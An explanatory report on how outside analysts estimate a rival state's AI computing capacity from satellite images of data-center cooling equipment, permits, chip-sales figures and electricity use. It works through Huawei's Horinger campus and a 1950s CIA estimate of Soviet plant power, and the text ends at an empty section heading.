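# What outsiders can observe of a rival state's frontier AI program

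## What outsiders are trying to estimate, and from what

A frontier AI program consists of the chips, electricity, buildings, data, researchers and methods that a country or company uses to build AI models near the limit of what is currently possible, along with the models themselves. Much of this is secret, so a government that wants to know how advanced a rival's program is must rely partly on what the rival chooses to reveal and partly on what the government can detect itself.

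Some of what outsiders know comes from cooperative access, which is information a state gives willingly through dialogue, inspection, joint testing or disclosure. If that access ended, officials would no longer meet, neither side would let the other test its models, and companies would stop publishing figures about their hardware. Ministers would still need an estimate of how far ahead or behind the rival is.

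The United States and China are not in that position at the end of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging testing practices falls well short of letting a rival test a model. The new channels could also close again. In the week that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington moved to tighten Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent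 says* (2026).

Outsiders would lose different information if talks, joint testing or company disclosure ended. Talks give officials a sense of where a rival's program is heading. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures, in remarks that Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Joint testing directly examines what the rival's models can do, although Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the tester must first make sure of having the right model. Company disclosure provides specific figures about hardware. For example, Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and chip count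 in a 2024 report. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware from public sources, has drawn on that report.

### The parts of a program

The physical part of an AI program is hard to hide completely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of specialised chips that draw as much power as small cities, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years. The chips, which do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel, sit in servers with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat.

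Besides hardware, a program needs researchers to choose a model's design, collect and clean the data, and work out the methods that make training succeed. The finished model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that fits on a few disks, so a program's most valuable product is also the part that leaves the smallest physical trace.

To train a model, a developer passes data through it and adjusts its parameters after each step, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing an answer to each request while the parameters stay fixed. The same data center can do both. Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data center as a site that may experiment on, train and deploy models.

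Training a model and using it to answer requests differ technically mainly in the traffic between chips. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, whereas chips that answer requests need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart base a proposal on this difference. A group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside could still serve text to users, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. A state without such a restriction can switch a building between training and answering requests without changing anything on the roof.

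### Signatures, indicators and estimates

An observable signature is a trace of a program that an outsider can detect without the consent of the people running it, such as a row of cooling fans, heat in an infrared image or a customs record of a server shipment. A signature becomes an indicator when an analyst uses it as evidence for a particular claim. An estimate is a number with a range around it.

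A case from Mississippi shows the difference between a signature, an indicator and an estimate. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, researchers at Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. The land and the buildings were signatures. The buildings matched an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana, which made them an indicator that Amazon was building there. A figure for the site's power in megawatts, with error bars, would be an estimate.

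The distinction matters because observers can misread a real signature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a building as large as a data hall, but with only trucks and loading areas around its edges, is probably a warehouse. A signature can also support some claims better than others. A new substation is good evidence of more electricity, weaker evidence of more AI chips, and hardly any evidence of a better model.

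States gather signatures partly by national technical means, an arms-control term for collecting information remotely without the other side's help, such as by satellite or signals interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to cover remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It pairs each method with a way to defeat it, such as putting a data center underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies or making chips at home.

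Open-source intelligence draws on material that anyone can read or buy. TechSpot uses the term for Epoch AI's map of American data centers, which combines satellite imagery with local building permits. Open-source and secret collection are now less distinct, because commercial satellite images can show individual fans on a cooling unit.

Specialists disagree about how far to rely on such evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than their six main layers of verification. Human, cyber and signals intelligence together make up one of the six, though they call its effectiveness unclear. But their standard is demanding, because they want states to confirm that even a determined cheat is not breaking an agreement. Weaker evidence is still useful to a government with no agreement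 to enforce, which needs only a best estimate with a realistic range of uncertainty.

### The chain of inference

Estimates that start from hardware follow one sequence, and an analyst can enter it at more than one point:

building → IT power → number and type of chips → compute stock → training compute → effective compute → capability

IT power is the electricity, in megawatts, that a data center can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Analysts usually estimate it by counting and measuring the cooling equipment outside the building. This assumes the owner sized the cooling to fit the computers and that the cooling is visible. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI, such a building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

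Dividing a site's IT power by the power needed per chip gives an estimate of how many chips it holds. Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. The servers and other computing equipment also need power, so for servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74. This gives 1,740 watts per chip and about 57,000 chips. The weak point is the type of chip, which satellites cannot see. Where Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type from the owner and the date, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site operational by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

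The compute stock is all the AI chips a country or company can use. To estimate it by adding up known sites, an analyst also has to make a large allowance for sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

The alternative to studying buildings is to count chips as they leave factories or cross borders. Scher and Thiergart prefer this method for monitoring an agreement, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a covert data center may be hard to detect. Counting chips also requires assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, even if they are not yet switched on, and does not explicitly subtract retired chips. In most of its ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

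Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP. At this stage, the estimate begins to depend more on assumptions than on observations. An analyst must assume what share of the chips trained a single model, for how long, and at what utilisation, meaning the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. Each of the 57,000 chips discussed above is assumed to have a peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If all of them train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the total is about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of them train it for 30 days at 30% utilisation, the total is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These totals differ by a factor of eight, though the site would look the same from above in both cases.

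Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing relative to a fixed baseline. To estimate it, an analyst must assume something about the quality of the rival's methods, which have no visible physical signs such as cooling towers. To estimate capability from effective compute, the analyst must also assume that the past relationship between effective compute and performance holds for this developer and for the tasks the government cares about. If the rival has released a model, analysts can test it directly and skip the whole chain of estimates, but only for that model.

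### The H100-equivalent

Analysts need a common unit to add up different chips, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion takes one line:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak performance. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The hypothetical 100 MW site comes to about 116,000 H100e. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's actual data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e.

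Two details cause errors. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a chip's speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. This doubles the figure without helping most workloads, so Epoch AI halves it. Published totals may also use a different number format from the chip speed they are divided by. Tao noted in *China's AI compute centers* (2025) that China reported 788 EFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of AI computing capacity by June 2025, measured at 16 bits. Chips usually run about twice as fast at 8 bits, so the total corresponds to roughly 800,000 H100e. Dividing the 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed would give half as many.

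The H100e measures theoretical arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, though a chip does no useful work while it waits for data, and networking, which large training runs depend on. It also leaves out software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A hundred thousand H100e of Huawei chips will therefore probably do less training in a month than a hundred thousand actual H100s, but the H100e doesn't measure how much less.

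### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Outsiders try to estimate how much computing capacity exists, who uses it, what they use it for, and what models result. These are separate questions, but an answer to one is often presented as an answer to another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which covers only how much capacity there is and where it is.

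Knowing who owns AI chips does not establish who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for individual sites are often secret. Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute developers use from the compute they own.

What the chips are used for is even harder to estimate. A sevenfold gap in capacity need not mean a sevenfold gap in the largest training run, because the country with less capacity can put a larger share of its chips into one model while the other serves customers. Baker and colleagues explain that even with an agreement and inspectors, states would have to check both that the declared uses of a data center are true and that there are no undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measures such as power consumption alone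 can identify a workload when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Even two developers with the same chips and the same purpose can produce models of different quality.

### One country is easier to see than the other

The same methods produce narrower ranges for American hardware than for Chinese hardware. US data centers normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit documents give the number and capacity of the generators, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI starts its estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales from the revenue the companies report to investors. Reporters also find sites, such as the Amazon buildings in Mississippi, which Epoch AI first learned about from the *New York Times*.

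Records abroad are patchier, and in China even the substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings. The Chinese government publishes national totals, but outsiders can't work out from a single national figure which sites, owners or chips it covers. An analyst in Beijing is therefore better placed to estimate the number of chips in American data centers than an analyst in Washington is to estimate the number in Chinese ones. Who uses the chips, and for what, is often secret in both countries.

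American records need checking too. Permits describe plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. In a real break in relations, the American advantage in openness would hold up better for some kinds of record than for others. Companies can stop making voluntary statements overnight, but the law requires permits and securities filings, and the US government would have to change its own rules to hide them.

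## Satellite images and the power capacity of a known data center

The cooling equipment outside a data center is the best visible clue to how much computing hardware the building can run. An owner will not let billions of dollars' worth of chips overheat and has little reason to buy far more cooling than the chips need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also cites this equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites.

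### Recognising the building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes, and they stand around the building or on its roof. The backup generators, usually diesel, form a neat row along the building and have no fans. An American substation looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. Substations in China are often enclosed, but they still have cables coming out of them.

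An analyst also has to tell one kind of cooling equipment from another. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a smaller, box-shaped refrigeration machine with a grid of small fans. Each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 24 of them. An air-cooled condenser blows outside air over sealed pipes without evaporating water, but its large fans can look like a cooling tower's from above.

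How much of this an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images at 10 metres per pixel. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is only about half a pixel wide, so it cannot be seen, but cleared land, new buildings and finished roofs can. A series of these images is enough to date the stages of construction. Google Earth has sharper free images, but the user cannot choose their dates.

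At 30 centimetres per pixel, the same fan is 18 pixels wide, and an analyst can count and measure the fans on each unit. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimetres per pixel sharp enough to show most features of a data center, but not the small fans on air-cooled chillers. It estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A recent, sharp image of one site can cost several thousand dollars, and cloud can obscure the site.

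Outsiders can check a company's claims about construction progress even with free satellite images. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. A Google Earth image from April 3 shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the Federation of American Scientists judged from later images that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Images taken before the roof goes on are also useful because the foundations sometimes show how many rows of server racks the hall will hold.

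### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power with a statistical model of cooling equipment, which it built from the specifications of hundreds of products. The analyst identifies the type of unit, counts the units, and measures the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up. The model turns these measurements into a cooling capacity per unit, and two formulas do the rest:

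IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling overhead arises because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 MW of IT power would then need a total of 120 or 140 MW, depending on the operator.

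A third formula leads from power to chips, and splits the allowance for other computing equipment into two parts:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. The chip count then converts to H100e in the usual way.

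When a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, analysts can estimate the site's power capacity from the chip count instead of the reverse. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can seldom use it.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is the worked example in the Epoch AI documentation. An aerial image shows a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. For comparison, a state permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute through the towers. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

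144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The permit's figure covers twice as many towers, so the apparent close match is misleading. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environment and energy department, gives a total of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would handle half that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

The model's 210.5 MW probably covers both buildings, while the caption describes only one; otherwise, the model was wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but far too low with 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* lists three buildings at another Google site, in Iowa, with a total of 237 MW, which is also 79 MW each, and the newest building also has seven towers. The check on the model is therefore probably still valid,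 but it applies to 14 towers, not seven.

The Omaha estimates of computing capacity also depend heavily on which chips the buildings are assumed to hold. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of the three finished buildings but estimates their computing capacity at about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100e. The third building opened later, so the model assumes it holds newer Google chips. The images contribute only the opening date to this difference.

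### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

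These results make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

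Additional sources narrow the range. Epoch AI had six values for the total facility power of each building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports and some from its own models. The values ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW. Few Chinese sites have that many sources. The database also consists mostly of American sites, and cooling equipment can look different in other countries, so the error for a Chinese site may well be larger than a factor of 1.4.

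The worst published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they evaporate no water. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reported that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across.

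A rough calculation reproduces the error. At the Omaha permit's rate of about 7.6 MW per fan, 172 cooling-tower fans would remove 1.3 GW of heat, and somewhat more allowing for their larger size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 MW, a quarter of the mistaken figure. The analysts noticed the problem because the result was absurd. If a misidentification doubled the estimate for a site in Inner Mongolia, the result might look reasonable, and no company statement would contradict it.

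The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. For now, an analyst has to estimate such a building's power capacity from its generators, substation or permits.

The Omaha permit can be used to test the generator method. NDEE lists 81 large diesel generators for the two buildings and the rate at which each burns fuel. Assuming 40% efficiency, they can supply about 235 MW. Two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each would need about 190 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, which leaves a sensible margin for spares. However, an analyst with only a satellite image could count the generators but not read their ratings. Some owners also install far less backup power than the site's peak demand, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

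### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the fullest public application of these methods to a Chinese site. It examines a Huawei campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, using commercial satellite images, Huawei documents, local announcements and estimates of chip sales. Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, called West, South and North, where villages had stood.

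All three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, so their shape is little guide to what is inside, but their cooling differs a great deal. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South zone carry many more units. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. Because the North roofs had so little cooling equipment and had not changed for at least six months, Cottier and Bye concluded that the buildings there were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

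That left four buildings that looked complete and had dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. Their combined IT power capacity, estimated with the cooling model, was 286 MW.

The analysts then had to work out which of the four were running. The exterior has to be finished first, with the cooling units, generators and car park in place and the cranes gone. The analysts also looked for signs of activity, including the visible clouds of condensed water vapour that working cooling towers can give off. One image from March 2026 appears to show such clouds over the first West building.

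The other sign is a coloured "ghost" around a fan. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. Epoch AI saw these ghosts on some fans at three of the Horinger buildings. Parked cars were a further hint at one of the three.

None of these signs proves that a building is full of working chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records coloured ghosts on a few fans at a Meta site in Alabama but lists the site at 0 MW because construction was unfinished. Analysts can sometimes add drone video or thermal images, but people outside China can't readily fly drones over sites in Inner Mongolia.

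According to Epoch AI, the campus's first West building was running by June 2025, with 42 MW. A South building was running by May 2026, bringing the total to 87 MW, and a second South building by August 2026, bringing it to 170 MW. The fourth building, in the West zone, showed no signs of operation. Epoch AI inferred from a local government notice that its construction was complete around September 23, 2026, and allowed three more months for installing servers, so it expects the building to start up in late December.

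The drop from 286 MW to 170 MW has two causes. First, some of the racks a building has room for may not be installed or in use. The reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, is about 76%. Epoch AI applies that rate to each building, which reduces 286 MW to about 216 MW. Second, one building is not yet running, and subtracting 46 MW for it leaves 170 MW.

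The occupancy rate used in the calculation describes a whole district and may not fit Huawei's AI halls. The estimate of computing capacity would rise by about a third if the three running buildings were full, and fall by about a third if they were half full. Vacancy in Chinese data centers is also disputed. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) complain that reports keep citing high vacancy rates and that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

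### From megawatts to chips

Cottier and Bye inferred which chips Horinger uses from estimates of how many of each type Huawei had sold by a given date, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the first building contains a mixture of Huawei's Ascend 910C and its older 910B, and that the others contain only the 910C. By their estimate, the three running buildings together hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B.

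According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C performs at about 0.76 H100e. The operational chips therefore add up to about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11% of the 910C chips sold, which is plausible for a flagship site. But the check uses the same sales estimates that determined the chip mix, so it cannot reveal an error in them.

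| Step | Figure for Horinger | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with enough cooling for AI | 4 | Images |
| IT power capacity | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Share of racks in use | about 76% | A reported rate for the whole district |
| Buildings running | 3 | Images and a local government notice |
| IT power in operation | 170 MW | The four rows above |
| Type of chip | Almost all Ascend 910C | Estimated sales and an assumed delay |
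| Number of chips | about 113,000 | IT power and the assumed chip types |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | Number of chips and Huawei's figures for their speed |

A comparison with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Cottier and Bye call the world's largest AI data center, shows how much the chip assumptions matter. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW of IT power in August 2026, about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity but less than six times its power. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing per watt because it uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips rather than Huawei's. With equally efficient chips, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e.

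That possibility is remote for a campus that Huawei built and fills with its own products. The assumption is weaker where one company runs the building and another may own the chips. VNET's campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of only two Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye considered likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the campus at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e and assumes it uses the Ascend 910C. It describes the chips as "possibly" ByteDance's.

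The power estimate for Colossus 2 also rests on more direct evidence than the one for Horinger. In the S-1 filing for its share offering, SpaceX disclosed how many chips Colossus 2 has and how much power they draw. These figures imply at least 830 MW for the AI servers, and Epoch AI multiplied that by the usual factor of 1.14 to get 946 MW. It used images only to check the result. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Outsiders have no such filing for Horinger, so the main figure has to come from the cooling model.

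Even at the top of its range, 141,000 H100e, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's August capacity. The American site has kept growing, and Epoch AI now lists it at 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times the central estimate for Horinger. Only one further AI building was under construction at Horinger in August 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to open before early 2028. Comparing these two sites does not show how the two countries compare overall, since a country can spread its chips over many smaller buildings.

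Specialists have disagreed about whether satellite images can support estimates like these. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are hard to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists cites their argument but replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The later work supports both positions. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one, but the information about the chips at Horinger came from sales estimates. The images also show only how much power the site could use, not how much it does use, because an analyst can count the fans but can't see how fast they turn.

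### What images cannot show

Satellite images do not show who uses a data center, and documents often don't either. The Omaha permit is in the name of a company called Westwood Solutions LLC, and Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as only a "likely" user of Microsoft's Fairwater. It lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of Colossus 2, which it could do because the companies' agreements were public. A rival government can conceal which laboratory uses a building without changing anything outdoors.

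The workload is just as hard to see. According to Huawei's documents, Horinger has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly to train and run large models. Cottier and Bye infer from this that much of the campus specialises in AI, but they think the campus probably serves many different users. Images also can't show how well the software works, and so can't show what utilisation Horinger's chips achieve.

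## Electricity use and what it says about activity inside

Cooling equipment indicates a site's power capacity, the most electricity it could draw. Energy use, the electricity a site consumes over a month or a year, depends on how heavily the owner uses the chips. The load pattern, how the draw rises and falls from second to second, can give clues about the kind of work the chips are doing. Total energy use does not show this pattern, because a site that averages 60 MW uses 1,440 MWh a day whether its draw stays level or swings between 50 and 70 MW every second.

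| Quantity | What it reveals | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity, in megawatts | The most the site could draw | Anyone with sharp images, permits or maps of power lines |
| Energy use, in megawatt-hours | How heavily the owner used the site on average | The owner and the electricity supplier; others only roughly |
| Load pattern, in megawatts from second to second | Whether the equipment follows a regular rhythm | Anyone with a fast meter on the site's supply; sometimes the grid operator |

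### The Urals estimate

In the 1950s, the CIA wanted to know how much nuclear material Soviet plants in the Urals were producing. A plant's output was proportional to the electricity it used, so the CIA could estimate output from electricity use. Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves estimated that use with the help of a censored magazine photograph.

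The agency tried two methods. Its economic analysts estimated how many kilowatt-hours of electricity the region generated and subtracted what ordinary customers used. Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, worked in megawatts and traced the lines and generators that fed each plant. Managers doubted that either method would ever give reliable figures.

The photograph, published in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* in July 1958, showed a grid control room in Sverdlovsk with a diagram of the Urals network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges. Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station because its power lines connected as they did in a diagram from a Soviet trade journal. Reeves then used published reports of new lines from that station to identify a substation near Sverdlovsk, and from there other power stations. Reeves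 could check some identifications by counting generators. The board showed eight at one station, which matched the number a British delegation had seen there.

Reeves took five months to work out the diagram and its implications, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. One Soviet book gave the length of a power line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and instead arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

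In April 1959, Reeves estimated the enrichment plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. The estimate for a plutonium site at Kyshtym was 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, and for a third, unidentified site up to 100 MW. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant that July, and the images showed that the estimate for the plant was only about 10% too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on the estimate for that site.

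The enrichment plant was an unusually easy target because it was so large compared with everything around it. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later study that also used satellite photographs, put the area's available generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. A plant drawing 1,000 MW would have needed about a seventh of that.

Even knowing the electricity supply, US intelligence could not be sure how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. By 1965, according to Oleg Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, it had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the plants but was very uncertain how efficiently they used it. It had also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which need far less electricity for the same output. A pilot centrifuge plant had started up in 1957 at the site whose power supply Reeves estimated. Estimates of AI computing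 based on electricity use have the same weakness, because computing per watt varies, as it does between Colossus 2 and Horinger.

### Heat, power lines and statistics

An outsider can also look for heat from working chillers and from transformers, which warm up as more current passes through them. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The company says the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active. SatVu did not convert the heat into megawatts or compare the image with the site's meter readings. Analysts studying Horinger looked for blurred fans and clouds of vapour. A thermal image could give more direct evidence of which buildings there are running.

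Older thermal satellites are much less useful for this. Landsat-8 has a resolution of 100 metres, so a whole data hall may fill only a few pixels, and cloud often blocks the view. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that SatVu's HotSat-2 can take 3.5-metre images by day and night, but that its infrared band is poorly suited to measuring water temperature precisely. This matters if a site releases its heat into a lake or the sea. In 1945, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, argued for building the first plutonium complex beside a lake. He warned in a letter quoted by Bukharin that cooling towers would produce visible steam.

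A series of thermal images is better evidence than a single image. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a steady temperature over time may show that a data center is in use, although they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from others.

New substations and power lines can appear before the computers do. Some of the techniques for studying them have changed little since the 1950s. Reeves used the width of a strip cleared through the forest in one balloon photograph to infer that the route probably carried two lines. But a line's capacity only limits what a customer can take from the grid, and the customer may use much less or generate electricity on site.

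Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that monitoring power use requires the electricity supplier's cooperation and fails if a site generates its own power off the grid. Large gas turbines are visible from above, but a reactor might be easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

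Analysts can apply a modern version of the CIA's subtraction method to official electricity statistics, but a data center usually uses too small a share of a province's electricity for the method to work well. Horinger's 170 MW of running IT power, with a peak PUE of 1.4, would mean about 2.1 TWh a year at full load. That is 0.4% of the total in a province that uses 500 TWh a year. A 1% error in the estimate for all other customers would be more than twice the campus's consumption. The method works better for a small district with one very large customer, if the authorities publish figures at that level.

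The electricity supplier's own records would be far more useful. Dividing a site's average power draw by its capacity shows how heavily the owner uses it. Scher and Thiergart also propose comparing the actual draw with what the declared chips should need, to detect undeclared ones. They warn that this is difficult if a building mixes old and new chips, or AI and other computing.

### Why a steady load is ambiguous

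A data center that runs day and night draws a large, fairly constant amount of power when averaged over minutes or hours, but so do other businesses. Bitcoin miners, for example, also fill buildings with specialised chips and lose income whenever the machines stop. The Rockdale site in SatVu's image is a bitcoin mine, and it has the same kinds of chillers and substations an analyst would look for at an AI site.

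Cryptocurrency miners are a large part of the computing load on some grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which large loads cut their draw by at least 100 MW after a disturbance. Cryptocurrency mining was involved in 28 of them, and traditional data centers in none. An analyst who assumed that every large new electronic load in Texas was AI would often have been wrong.

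Heavy industry causes the same problem. Aluminium smelters run continuously, and Reeves knew of a large power station in the Urals that mainly supplied one. The atomic sites stood out on the control-room board because they had large substations with no city to serve. Reeves also already had rough locations for the known or suspected sites. The electricity evidence was much better for estimating the size of a suspected site than for discovering what it did.

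Rapid changes in load don't prove that a site is training AI either, because electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, also cause them. In a May 2026 alert, NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, named these furnaces and AI training as the loads most likely to cause sustained oscillations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a Texas reliability official has also compared the load profiles of AI data centers to those of steel mills.

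### The rhythm of training

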